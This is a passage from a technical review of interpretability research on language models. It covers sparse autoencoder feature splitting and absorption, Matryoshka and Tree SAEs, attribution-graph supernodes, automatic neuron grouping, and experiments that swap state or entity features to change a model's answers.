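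"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger one, a method the paper calls stitching. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature contains information the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel feature. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that content and now adds it twice. Such a feature can instead replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper sorts features by how similar their decoder directions are to those in the smaller dictionary.

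Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller one. One of these features fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The researchers could turn one dictionary into the next by adding the unmatched features and then swapping groups of matching ones, and both steps improved reconstruction on average.

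Some features in the larger SAEs closely matched several features in the smaller one. This suggests that the larger SAEs had combined separate concepts rather than split one into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would fire on a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, so only one would fire on the same square. As with absorption, the sparser solution hides the broad concepts, but here neither concept implies the other.

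To find out whether narrow features have parts, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Each training example for this meta-SAE was the direction of one of the 49,152 features in a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The labels of these parts were often recognisable:

| Feature in the original SAE | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
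|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

As a check, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts' directions were also similar to those of features in a small SAE trained on GPT-2's activations in the usual way.

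The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the original directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. The decomposition also does not prove that GPT-2 uses "Germany" and "scientists" separately when it completes a sentence about Einstein. The parts are still too coarse for editing individual facts. The "Germany" part could reflect Einstein's birthplace, his first language, or only that his name often appears near mentions of Germany, so removing it would not be the same as changing any one of these.

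### Matryoshka SAEs and other nested designs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counteracts absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann and colleagues choose a set *M* of increasing dictionary sizes and minimise

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features only. A further term discourages dead features. For Gemma-2-2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss favours broad features among the first 2,048.

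In the Paris example, suppose the capital-city feature is among the first 2,048 and the Paris feature comes later. On Paris, the smallest dictionary has to rebuild *c* + *p* without the Paris feature. The squared error is 1 if the capital-city feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption now raises the loss in every nested dictionary that lacks the Paris feature.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the intended effect in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily" because a feature for that name had absorbed it. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a female-words feature that still fired on the name.

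The comparison in Gemma-2-2B is between a Matryoshka SAE and a standard BatchTopK SAE, both with about 40 active features per token. The last row of the table comes from separate, smaller dictionaries, the largest with 36,864 features.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
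| Variance in decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

Training Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer. The small loss in reconstruction seems hard to avoid. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the full dictionary's error, the SAE's effect on the model's predictions came closer to that of a standard SAE, but absorption got worse. The benefits also varied with the task. On models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know the board position at every move, Matryoshka SAEs recovered that position no better than other designs. The nested loss doesn't guarantee a stable dictionary either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that different training runs, or different numbers of active features, may not produce the same useful features.

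*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning narrow features to broader ones and letting a narrow feature fire only when its broader one does. For example, a Paris feature assigned to a capital-city feature could not fire unless the capital-city feature did. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 features, both this design and Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than a TopK SAE. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best but had more absorption than TopK, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that broad features cover all their cases.

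Cao and colleagues also found that firing together is weak evidence that one feature is a special case of another. One feature in their dictionary fired mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. A test based on firing alone therefore classed the political feature as a special case of the time feature. They ruled it out by also requiring both features' decoder directions to align with a probe trained to detect the narrower concept. Some assigned pairs in their own SAE still failed this requirement, and the SAE's rigid structure left many features dead.

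### Content that forms a continuous surface

The nested designs assume that concepts form a hierarchy of separate items, but some concepts, such as temperature or the year, vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent these concepts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" loosely to mean a low-dimensional curved shape in the activations, such as a curved line or surface, and say it is still unknown whether these shapes meet the mathematical definition.

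At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a bowl-like surface arranged by hue and lightness. To check that the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

An SAE could represent such a shape with a small, fixed group of features whose activations vary along it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could also divide the shape among many features that each fire on one stretch, which they call tiling. They trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka, and found neither in a clean form. Rebuilding a shape took many more features than it has dimensions, and these features overlapped. For the shape representing calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features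 for the last digit, which each fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

These results suggest why changing one feature can work badly. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. If Llama stores that date in the same way, changing it to 1942 would require changing both the decade and the last digit. Raising only one feature might produce an activation that matches no year. Bhalla and colleagues propose this explanation for unreliable steering, but their interventions moved between average activations, so they did not test it on SAE features directly. The explanation also applies less obviously to capitals, because no series of intermediate cities connects Paris to Rome the way the hours connect Wednesday to Thursday.

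Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of finding features that belong to the same shape. They correctly grouped the features for colours, days and temperature when they measured which features tend to fire together or tend not to, but not when they measured similarity between decoder directions. This complicates the stitching result, because Leask and colleagues sorted features by decoder direction. Some of their novel features might cover a new part of a familiar shape instead of a new concept.

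### Whether one level of granularity is the model's own

On current evidence, no single level has that status. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate for first letters is 0.49 with one kind of SAE and 0.05 with another. So whether the "starts with S" feature fires on "short" depends on how researchers trained the SAE.

The content that the broad and narrow features divide between them belongs to the model. Gemma used the S direction on "short" even though the SAE's main S feature was inactive there. It must also distinguish "short" from other words that start with S, so the same activation contains both broad and narrow information. The question of which feature is the real unit may have no answer, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

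The case that an SAE reflects the model's own divisions is perhaps strongest for Matryoshka SAEs, because their broad features have fewer unexplained gaps. Fewer gaps make a dictionary more useful, but they don't make its levels the model's own. Researchers choose the nested sizes, and a meta-SAE could still explain 42% of the variance in the features' directions with a much smaller set of shared parts.

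Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. A dictionary is suitable for editing the fact that Paris is the capital of France only if its capital-city feature fires on the relevant tokens. Even then, other features may add part of the same direction, so editing the capital-city feature alone may change only some of what the model uses to answer "Paris".

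## How features are grouped into supernodes, and what the groups contain

An answer such as "Paris" usually depends on many features, spread over several layers and tokens. To make an attribution graph of them readable, researchers merge similar features into supernodes with labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital". A label describes only what the supernode's members contribute on the graph's prompt, even though the supernode looks like a natural target for an edit. All the graphs in this section use transcoder features or plain neurons, not SAE features.

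### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. To see whether the model takes both steps, they replaced its MLPs with a CLT of 30 million features and traced which features led to the answer.

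Ameisen and colleagues describe the method in a companion paper. The CLT makes errors on any prompt, so they add the missing part back as uninterpretable error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model's output exactly on this prompt, and each feature's input becomes a simple sum. As with single-layer transcoders, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times a weight, but here the weight covers all the direct paths between them, including those through attention. For example, if a Dallas feature has activation 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely next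 tokens. A feature that fires on two tokens counts as two nodes.

In the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active on each token. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so its full graph probably has over 2,000 feature nodes. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes that have little influence on the answer. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

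$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Its size also depends heavily on the threshold. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27.

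### Merging features by hand

Many of the remaining nodes are near duplicates. One reason is that feature splitting affects CLTs as well as SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. Single-layer transcoders add another kind of duplicate, because similar features in successive layers can activate each other in a chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer.

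Researchers simplify the graph by grouping features that do the same job on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features fire on the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them. They grouped features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their links to other nodes, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering by decoder direction and by links in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge.

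In Lindsey and colleagues' short diagram for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" group promotes "Texas", the "capital" group promotes "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". A "say" label marks features that promote a particular next token or kind of token. The researchers concluded that the model takes both steps, alongside some shortcut reasoning.

They then tested the diagram on the real model by clamping each group to a negative multiple of its original activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. The next section covers another experiment, in which they exchanged Texas for another state.

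The researchers fixed the groups and labels before measuring these effects, which makes the results more convincing. But the Dallas prompt is a case where the method worked, and they estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What a label leaves out

A feature can belong to a supernode because of a small part of its meaning. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their "Michael Jordan" group included a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the name. They put it there because it was active on the name and contributed to the answer. The group also contained features for other celebrities.

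Plain neurons show the same thing in more detail. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the Dallas circuit in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What some of the members respond to |
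|---|---|---|
| capital | 6 | "capital" in English only; "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| state | 6 | "state" in English only; "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| say a capital | 4 | contexts whose descriptions all include "capital" |
| say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", in one case |

The six groups match those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Arora and colleagues found striking given that the model and the units were different. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they picked the neurons by hand and used fewer than a tenth of those traced. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, could change the model's top answer for every group except "state".

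Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. This makes no difference on this prompt, which mentions no other Texan city. It would matter for an edit, because multiplying a group's activations changes the MLP's output along each member's full direction, not just the part that concerns Dallas. Using this group to change how the model handles Dallas would probably also affect Houston.

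### ADAG, an automatic method for neurons

Grouping by hand is slow, and two researchers may group the same graph differently. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this grouping for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They applied it to 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" so that the groups would reflect what neurons do across many states.

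For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG computes an attribution profile with two parts. If *f* is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the *i*th input token's vector and $y_j$ the score of the *j*th candidate answer, the parts are

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = f\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f}.$$

The first profile measures how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token. The second measures how much the neuron raises or lowers each of the five most likely answers. Arora and colleagues use profiles because the text immediately around an activation may not explain it well. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers.

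The next step is to score how similar two neurons are. On each prompt, let *u* be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and *v* that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The score is the harmonic mean,

$$s = \frac{2uv}{u + v},$$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons passed the threshold for inclusion. If two neurons get their activation from the same tokens (*u* = 0.9) but push the answers differently (*v* = 0.1), the ordinary average would be 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Neurons with opposite effects on the answers score zero. This makes it unlikely that a group will contain members that cancel each other out when someone steers it.

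ADAG then treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and applies spectral clustering. If *S* is the matrix of scores and *D* a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total score, the method takes the eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

with the smallest eigenvalues. These place strongly linked neurons close together, and a standard clustering algorithm divides the result into groups. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups to 64 by hand. The boundaries between groups are soft. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and well separated, was only 0.19.

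To label a group, ADAG averages the profiles of the group's members. One language model writes candidate descriptions from these averages, and a second predicts the profile from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions, and a third model shortens it to a few words. On eight groups that people had put together, these descriptions scored about as well as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65).

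### What happens to "Austin" when a group is switched off

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues set the activations in each group to zero, one group at a time, and recorded the most likely answers. Their appendix covers 25 groups. Without intervention, the probability of "Austin" was 96.5%. A label that starts with "not" marks a group that suppresses the answers in brackets.

| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Next or new top answer |
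|---|---|---|
| capital city first token | 0.2% or less | Texas, 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| state name bias | 94.1% | The, 2.8% |
| state capitals broad | 94.9% | Texas, 2.5% |
| small state names | 94.9% | Texas, 2.5% |
| not[direct capital answers] | 95.3% | Texas, 2.5% |
| not[major city capitals] | 95.3% | The, 1.5% |
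| 16 others, including "western state capitals" | 96.1% to 96.9% | Texas, 1.2% to 2.0% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

The group with by far the largest effect, "capital city first token", is broad. It contributes to naming capitals in general, so it can't be used to change the capital of Texas alone. Switching it off also made "California" the top answer to the question about Los Angeles, which the model otherwise answers with "Sacramento".

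The "Dallas Texas" group is much narrower, but it combines the concepts Dallas and Texas, which Lindsey and colleagues kept apart. The grouping method is probably the reason. The question never mentions Texas, so a Texas neuron must get most of its activation from the token "Dallas", and its input profile will resemble that of a Dallas neuron. Both kinds of neuron also promote "Austin". Questions that name the state might have separated them.

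A group with a broad label doesn't necessarily have a broad effect. Switching off "state capitals broad" barely changed the answer, and switching off "western state capitals" left it at 96.5%. The labels also change within the appendix. In another part, "state capitals broad" is called "state responses" and described as promoting the names of states, not capitals, while "western state capitals" is called "Montana capitals". Someone who chose a group by its label could easily pick the wrong one.

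Switching off the same group can make the correct answer less likely on one question and more likely on another. Switching off "state name bias" lowered "Sacramento" to 74.2%. On the question about Georgia, most interventions left "Georgia" as the top answer and the correct "Atlanta" well behind, but switching off this group put "Atlanta" first, at 43.6%.

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model. Setting a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" to zero reduced "Austin" to 1.0%, while switching off most other groups left it above 99%. They describe this group as a broad one for capitals, although its label names only one city.

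### Annotation by a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach: describe every feature in words and have a language model sort the descriptions. They used single-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, with GPT-5 mini as the annotator. For each feature, GPT-5 mini saw five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. It then grouped the features in three phases:

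- it proposed groups for the 50 most influential features
- it assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, and could leave irrelevant ones out
- it reviewed the result, merging equivalent groups and moving misplaced features

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a related method that groups features by how they respond to a set of similar prompts.

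Some of the descriptions from the Dallas graph show that a supernode called "capital" could hide large differences between features. One feature fires on "capital" in texts about loans, markets and production. The annotator's instructions are to keep such alternative senses in a separate group. Another feature, labelled "say capital city", fires on words such as "in" and "from" before a place name and promotes Washington, Beijing and Canberra.

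The instructions also make the breadth of a group depend on the prompt. Patel and colleagues explain that, on the Dallas prompt, the surrounding Southern states might merge into one group while Texas keeps its own group. The annotator can therefore make groups of very different breadth from similar features, though this example is an illustration and not a measured result. On a prompt about Atlanta, the same rule would presumably separate Georgia and merge Texas with its neighbours.

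The method was compared with people's work on 15 graphs that researchers had already annotated. The graphs cover topics such as sport, grammar and addition, and do not include the Dallas prompt.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Correct feature chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% |
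| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% |

The number of supernodes hardly changed as the annotator saw more features. Most of the extra features went into existing supernodes, so a supernode's size depends strongly on how much someone has pruned the graph.

The last column comes from a test in which a language model read a description of a group and had to pick its one member out of ten features, so guessing would score 10%. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them by sorting the same kind of descriptions, while people also look at how the features are connected. In a second test, which asked a model to match groups with activating texts, people's groups scored 81.8% and the full automatic ones 83.2%. The results show that the groups are comparably interpretable, but neither test measures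 whether the annotator and the researchers put the same features together.

Groups can also score highly while explaining little. On addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had a label that named any arithmetic mechanism, although earlier work had found separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Most labels referred to individual digits or to numbers in general, yet the annotator's groups scored 87% on the first test.

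The method did better on capitals. Given 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, it found a group for the unmentioned state or country in 97. Setting that group's activations to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it. When Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on plain neurons, the annotator placed only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For the prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

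### Broad features and broad groups

A supernode can be broad because its features are broad or because someone merged narrow ones. Narrow features can still be edited separately. If a "Southern states" supernode contains separate features for Georgia, Louisiana and Arkansas, a researcher who wants to affect only Georgia can change just that feature. But if every feature responds to all three states, changing fewer of them won't make the edit any narrower.

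A member of a supernode can be broad even before it is grouped with others. In their work on the Dallas circuit, Arora and colleagues took the most influential neuron from the "say a capital" group and varied its activation from zero to twice the normal level on all 50 questions. On most of them, this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, each feature for "during" is active in only some contexts, and a general "say during" node exists only once a researcher has merged them.

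Merging can also give a group a label narrower than its members. For example, the two "Dallas" neurons respond to Houston and to Texas in general, so splitting the group would not give an editor anything specific to Dallas.

ADAG's labels do not distinguish these cases, because they describe the average profile of a group. A group of ten neurons that each promote one western state could have the same average as a group of ten that each promote all of them. The clustering doesn't rule out a group of single-state neurons, since it compares two neurons only on prompts where both are influential. To find out which kind of group "western state capitals" is, someone would have to steer its members one at a time on questions about different states, as Arora and colleagues did with the "say a capital" neuron.

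## What happens when one entity's features are swapped for another's

To test whether a group of features represents a place, researchers can suppress it, activate another place's group, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. They have done this for US states with transcoder features and for countries with SAE features. In the running example, they would suppress the features for France, activate those for Italy, and check whether the model now completes "The capital of France is" with "Rome". Such swaps often work, but the model could answer "Rome" either because the swap changed which city it treats as France's capital or because it now responds as though the prompt were about Italy. One question isn't enough to tell which.

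### Texas and California in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph suggested that the model completes the Dallas prompt using Texas as an intermediate step. If so, replacing the Texas features with another state's should change the capital it names. To find another state's features, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The new graph had the same structure, with feature groups for "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento". The researchers then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

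Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for other places. Features for places that were not US states needed a stronger activation to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanisms that a prompt about a state activates. If so, the strength a swap needs depends on the prompt as well as on the features.

The intervention used constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues describe in the companion paper. Because a CLT feature contributes to many layers, the researcher chooses one layer as the end of the intervention. Activations stay fixed at their altered values up to that layer, and knock-on effects can appear only after it. Any direct effect on another feature before that layer therefore automatically matches the graph and doesn't test it. The model's final answer is better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as the most important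 kind.

"Sacramento" is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but weaker evidence of what the swap changed. The model might be responding as though Dallas were in California, or as though Sacramento were the capital of Texas. Asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas would help distinguish these cases, since the answer would be Los Angeles in the first and Houston in the second. Lindsey and colleagues did not ask such a second question with the swap in place.

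### Grouping features with probe prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on thousands of pairs. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and an open CLT with about 2.5 million features. Because there were so many swaps, they had to group the features automatically.

For each prompt, a language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. The probes for Dallas include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Birardi and Paulo recorded where each feature was most active in each probe, and fixed rules then gave the feature one of four roles:

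- a feature that peaks on the same content word in nearly every probe represents that word
- a feature that peaks on several related content words represents a concept, such as the painter Edward Hopper
- a feature that is active across much of the sentence represents a relation or a context
- a feature that peaks on words like "is" or "the" shortly before a content word, and isn't in the earliest layers, is a "say" feature for that word

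One feature in layer 20 shows why the probes help. It fired weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a feature for that word. On the probes, it also fired on "as" and "the". It fired most strongly by far on the "the" just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

Features with the same role and name form a group. On the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". A person had already sorted 21 features from the same graph into five groups. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the automatic groups, compared with 30% for the manual ones. The automatic groups should cover more, because they contain over 20 times as many features.

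These labels still depend on the prompt. The method labelled the same fifteen features "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. These features probably promote state capitals in general, and the method named them after the only capital in the probes. If so, they can't determine which capital the model names, and a swap between Texas and California would have to rely on other features.

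### Swaps between all pairs of US states

In each swap, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing some city. The swap suppresses features from that city's graph and activates features from the graph of a city in another state. For a set of features *j*, the intervention changes the residual stream at layer *l* to

$$h^{(l)} + \sum_j M_j\, v_j\, d_j^{(l)},$$

where $v_j$ is the feature's original activation, $d_j^{(l)}$ is the direction it adds at that layer, and $M_j$ is the strength. By default, *M* was −2 for the features to suppress and 20 for those to activate. The attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, but Birardi and Paulo let them respond to the change, which makes success harder to get by construction.

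They divided each state's features into groups for the city, the state and the capital, and tried all seven combinations of these groups. The table gives the results for 2,450 ordered pairs of states at the default strength.

| Features swapped | New capital appeared |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and city | 15.8% |
| Capital and city | 15.9% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
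| State, capital and city | 31.5% |

Including the city features made the swap less effective. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that these features encode the model's input, while the state and capital features encode what it should output. The drop was even larger on prompts about who wrote the book in which a character appears. Swapping the book and author features worked on 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character features reduced this to 5.6%.

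Birardi and Paulo's main result, success on 72.8% of state pairs, is higher than any figure in the table. It counts a pair as a success if any of the seven combinations worked. Where the default strength failed, they also searched strengths between 0.1 and 20, stopping when the desired answer appeared. Most successful strengths from this search were near 2.4 or 6.9. Someone who had to pick one setting in advance could expect a success rate closer to 43.6%.

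Both figures also use a generous definition of success. An intervention counted as successful if the new answer, or a distinctive part of it, appeared anywhere in the model's continuation of up to ten tokens. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida, the continuation started with "Beach", and "Tallahassee" became likely only three tokens later.

The next table compares these rates with two controls and adds three other kinds of prompt. The book prompts are the ones just described. The product prompts ask who founded the company that makes a product, and the painting prompts ask for a painter's first name.

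| Prompts | Pairs | Best setting for each pair | Best single combination, default strength | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets contained features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer as the labelled sets. The high-influence sets contained the features with the most influence on the answer, added until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. For paintings, this control covered only 56 pairs, too few to show a clear difference. Paintings are a hard case partly because the answers are names such as "Claude" and "Pablo", which have many associations besides the painter.

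On the other prompts the labelled features did far better than both controls, so the labels carry information about what the features do. The size of the gap is less certain, because the result for the labelled features was the best of seven combinations, while the random control had three sets and the high-influence control had one. The random baseline figures for states also seem inconsistent. According to the appendix, single random sets at the default strength succeeded 4.6% of the time, yet the best of three sets with a search over strengths succeeded only 0.7% of the time, when it should do at least as well.

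Birardi and Paulo also recorded how far the new answer got ahead of its rivals. If $\ell_e(t)$ is the model's score for the first token of answer *e* at position *t*, the margin for the new answer *B* is

$$\max_{t \le 10}\left(\ell_B(t) - \max_{e \neq B} \ell_e(t)\right).$$

The margin is positive if the new answer beats every other answer in the dataset at any of the ten positions. For states, it averaged +6.15 with the labelled features, −1.23 with random ones and −1.92 with high-influence ones. But a high margin does not guarantee sensible text. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma had a margin of +13.3, but it failed because the model's first token was "AddTagHelper", a fragment of computer code. The same swap worked at a strength of 5.

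### Comparison with groups made by hand

Only the Dallas graph had a manual annotation, so Birardi and Paulo made Texas the target of every swap when comparing the two kinds of group. They used each of the other 49 states as a source.

| Features activated for Texas | Source states on which "Austin" appeared | Features activated per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Manual groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
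| 100 most influential features, without labels | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Manual groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The main text calls the last control random, but the appendix says it uses the manually chosen features with their labels mixed up. In every row the automatic groups determined which features to suppress, so the rows compare only the features for Texas.

About four well-chosen features did almost as well as nearly a hundred, though not in every swap. When Facebook was the target company, Birardi and Paulo tried the one, three, five and ten most influential features at several strengths and never got Mark Zuckerberg's name. The name appeared only when they used all 67 features in the Facebook set.

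In an earlier version of the Dallas test, success depended heavily on choosing the right subset of features. The high-influence features kept their automatic labels, so the software could try subsets such as the state features without the city features. With the labels, the top 200 features succeeded on 82% of source states, the same as the automatic groups, compared with 2% without the labels.

### Losing the old answer without gaining the new one

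Most swaps at the default settings removed the old answer, but many did not replace it with anything useful. The table shows swaps of all three kinds of feature at the default strength.

| Prompts | Old answer gone, labelled features | Old answer gone, random features | New answer appeared, labelled features | New answer appeared, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
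| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four kinds of prompt, random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled ones. Almost any strong disturbance can stop the model from outputting "Austin", but making it output "Sacramento" requires features that carry information about Sacramento, because the intervention has to raise that word above every other candidate. For 63% of state pairs, the labelled swap removed the old capital but did not produce the new one.

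Switching features off gives weaker evidence of what they represent than a swap that produces a specific new answer. If suppressing a "Texas" group makes "Austin" less likely, the group may represent Texas, or the intervention may have disrupted the model. Disruption is much less likely to change the answer to one specific alternative.

Some swaps produced the right entity but the wrong fact about it. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a Kansas city, instead of the capital, Topeka. Adjusting the strength did not help, and Birardi and Paulo concluded that the group labelled "Kansas" seemed to represent Kansas cities. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, the model favoured "Rift", the headset's name, over the founder, Palmer Luckey. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the company's features encode the identity of its product. In both cases,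 the label identified the entity correctly but did not show which of its attributes the features would promote.

### Countries and relations in SAE features

The swaps so far used transcoder features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features at each layer. They asked about the capital, currency and main language of ten countries, and also separated the country in each question from the relation.

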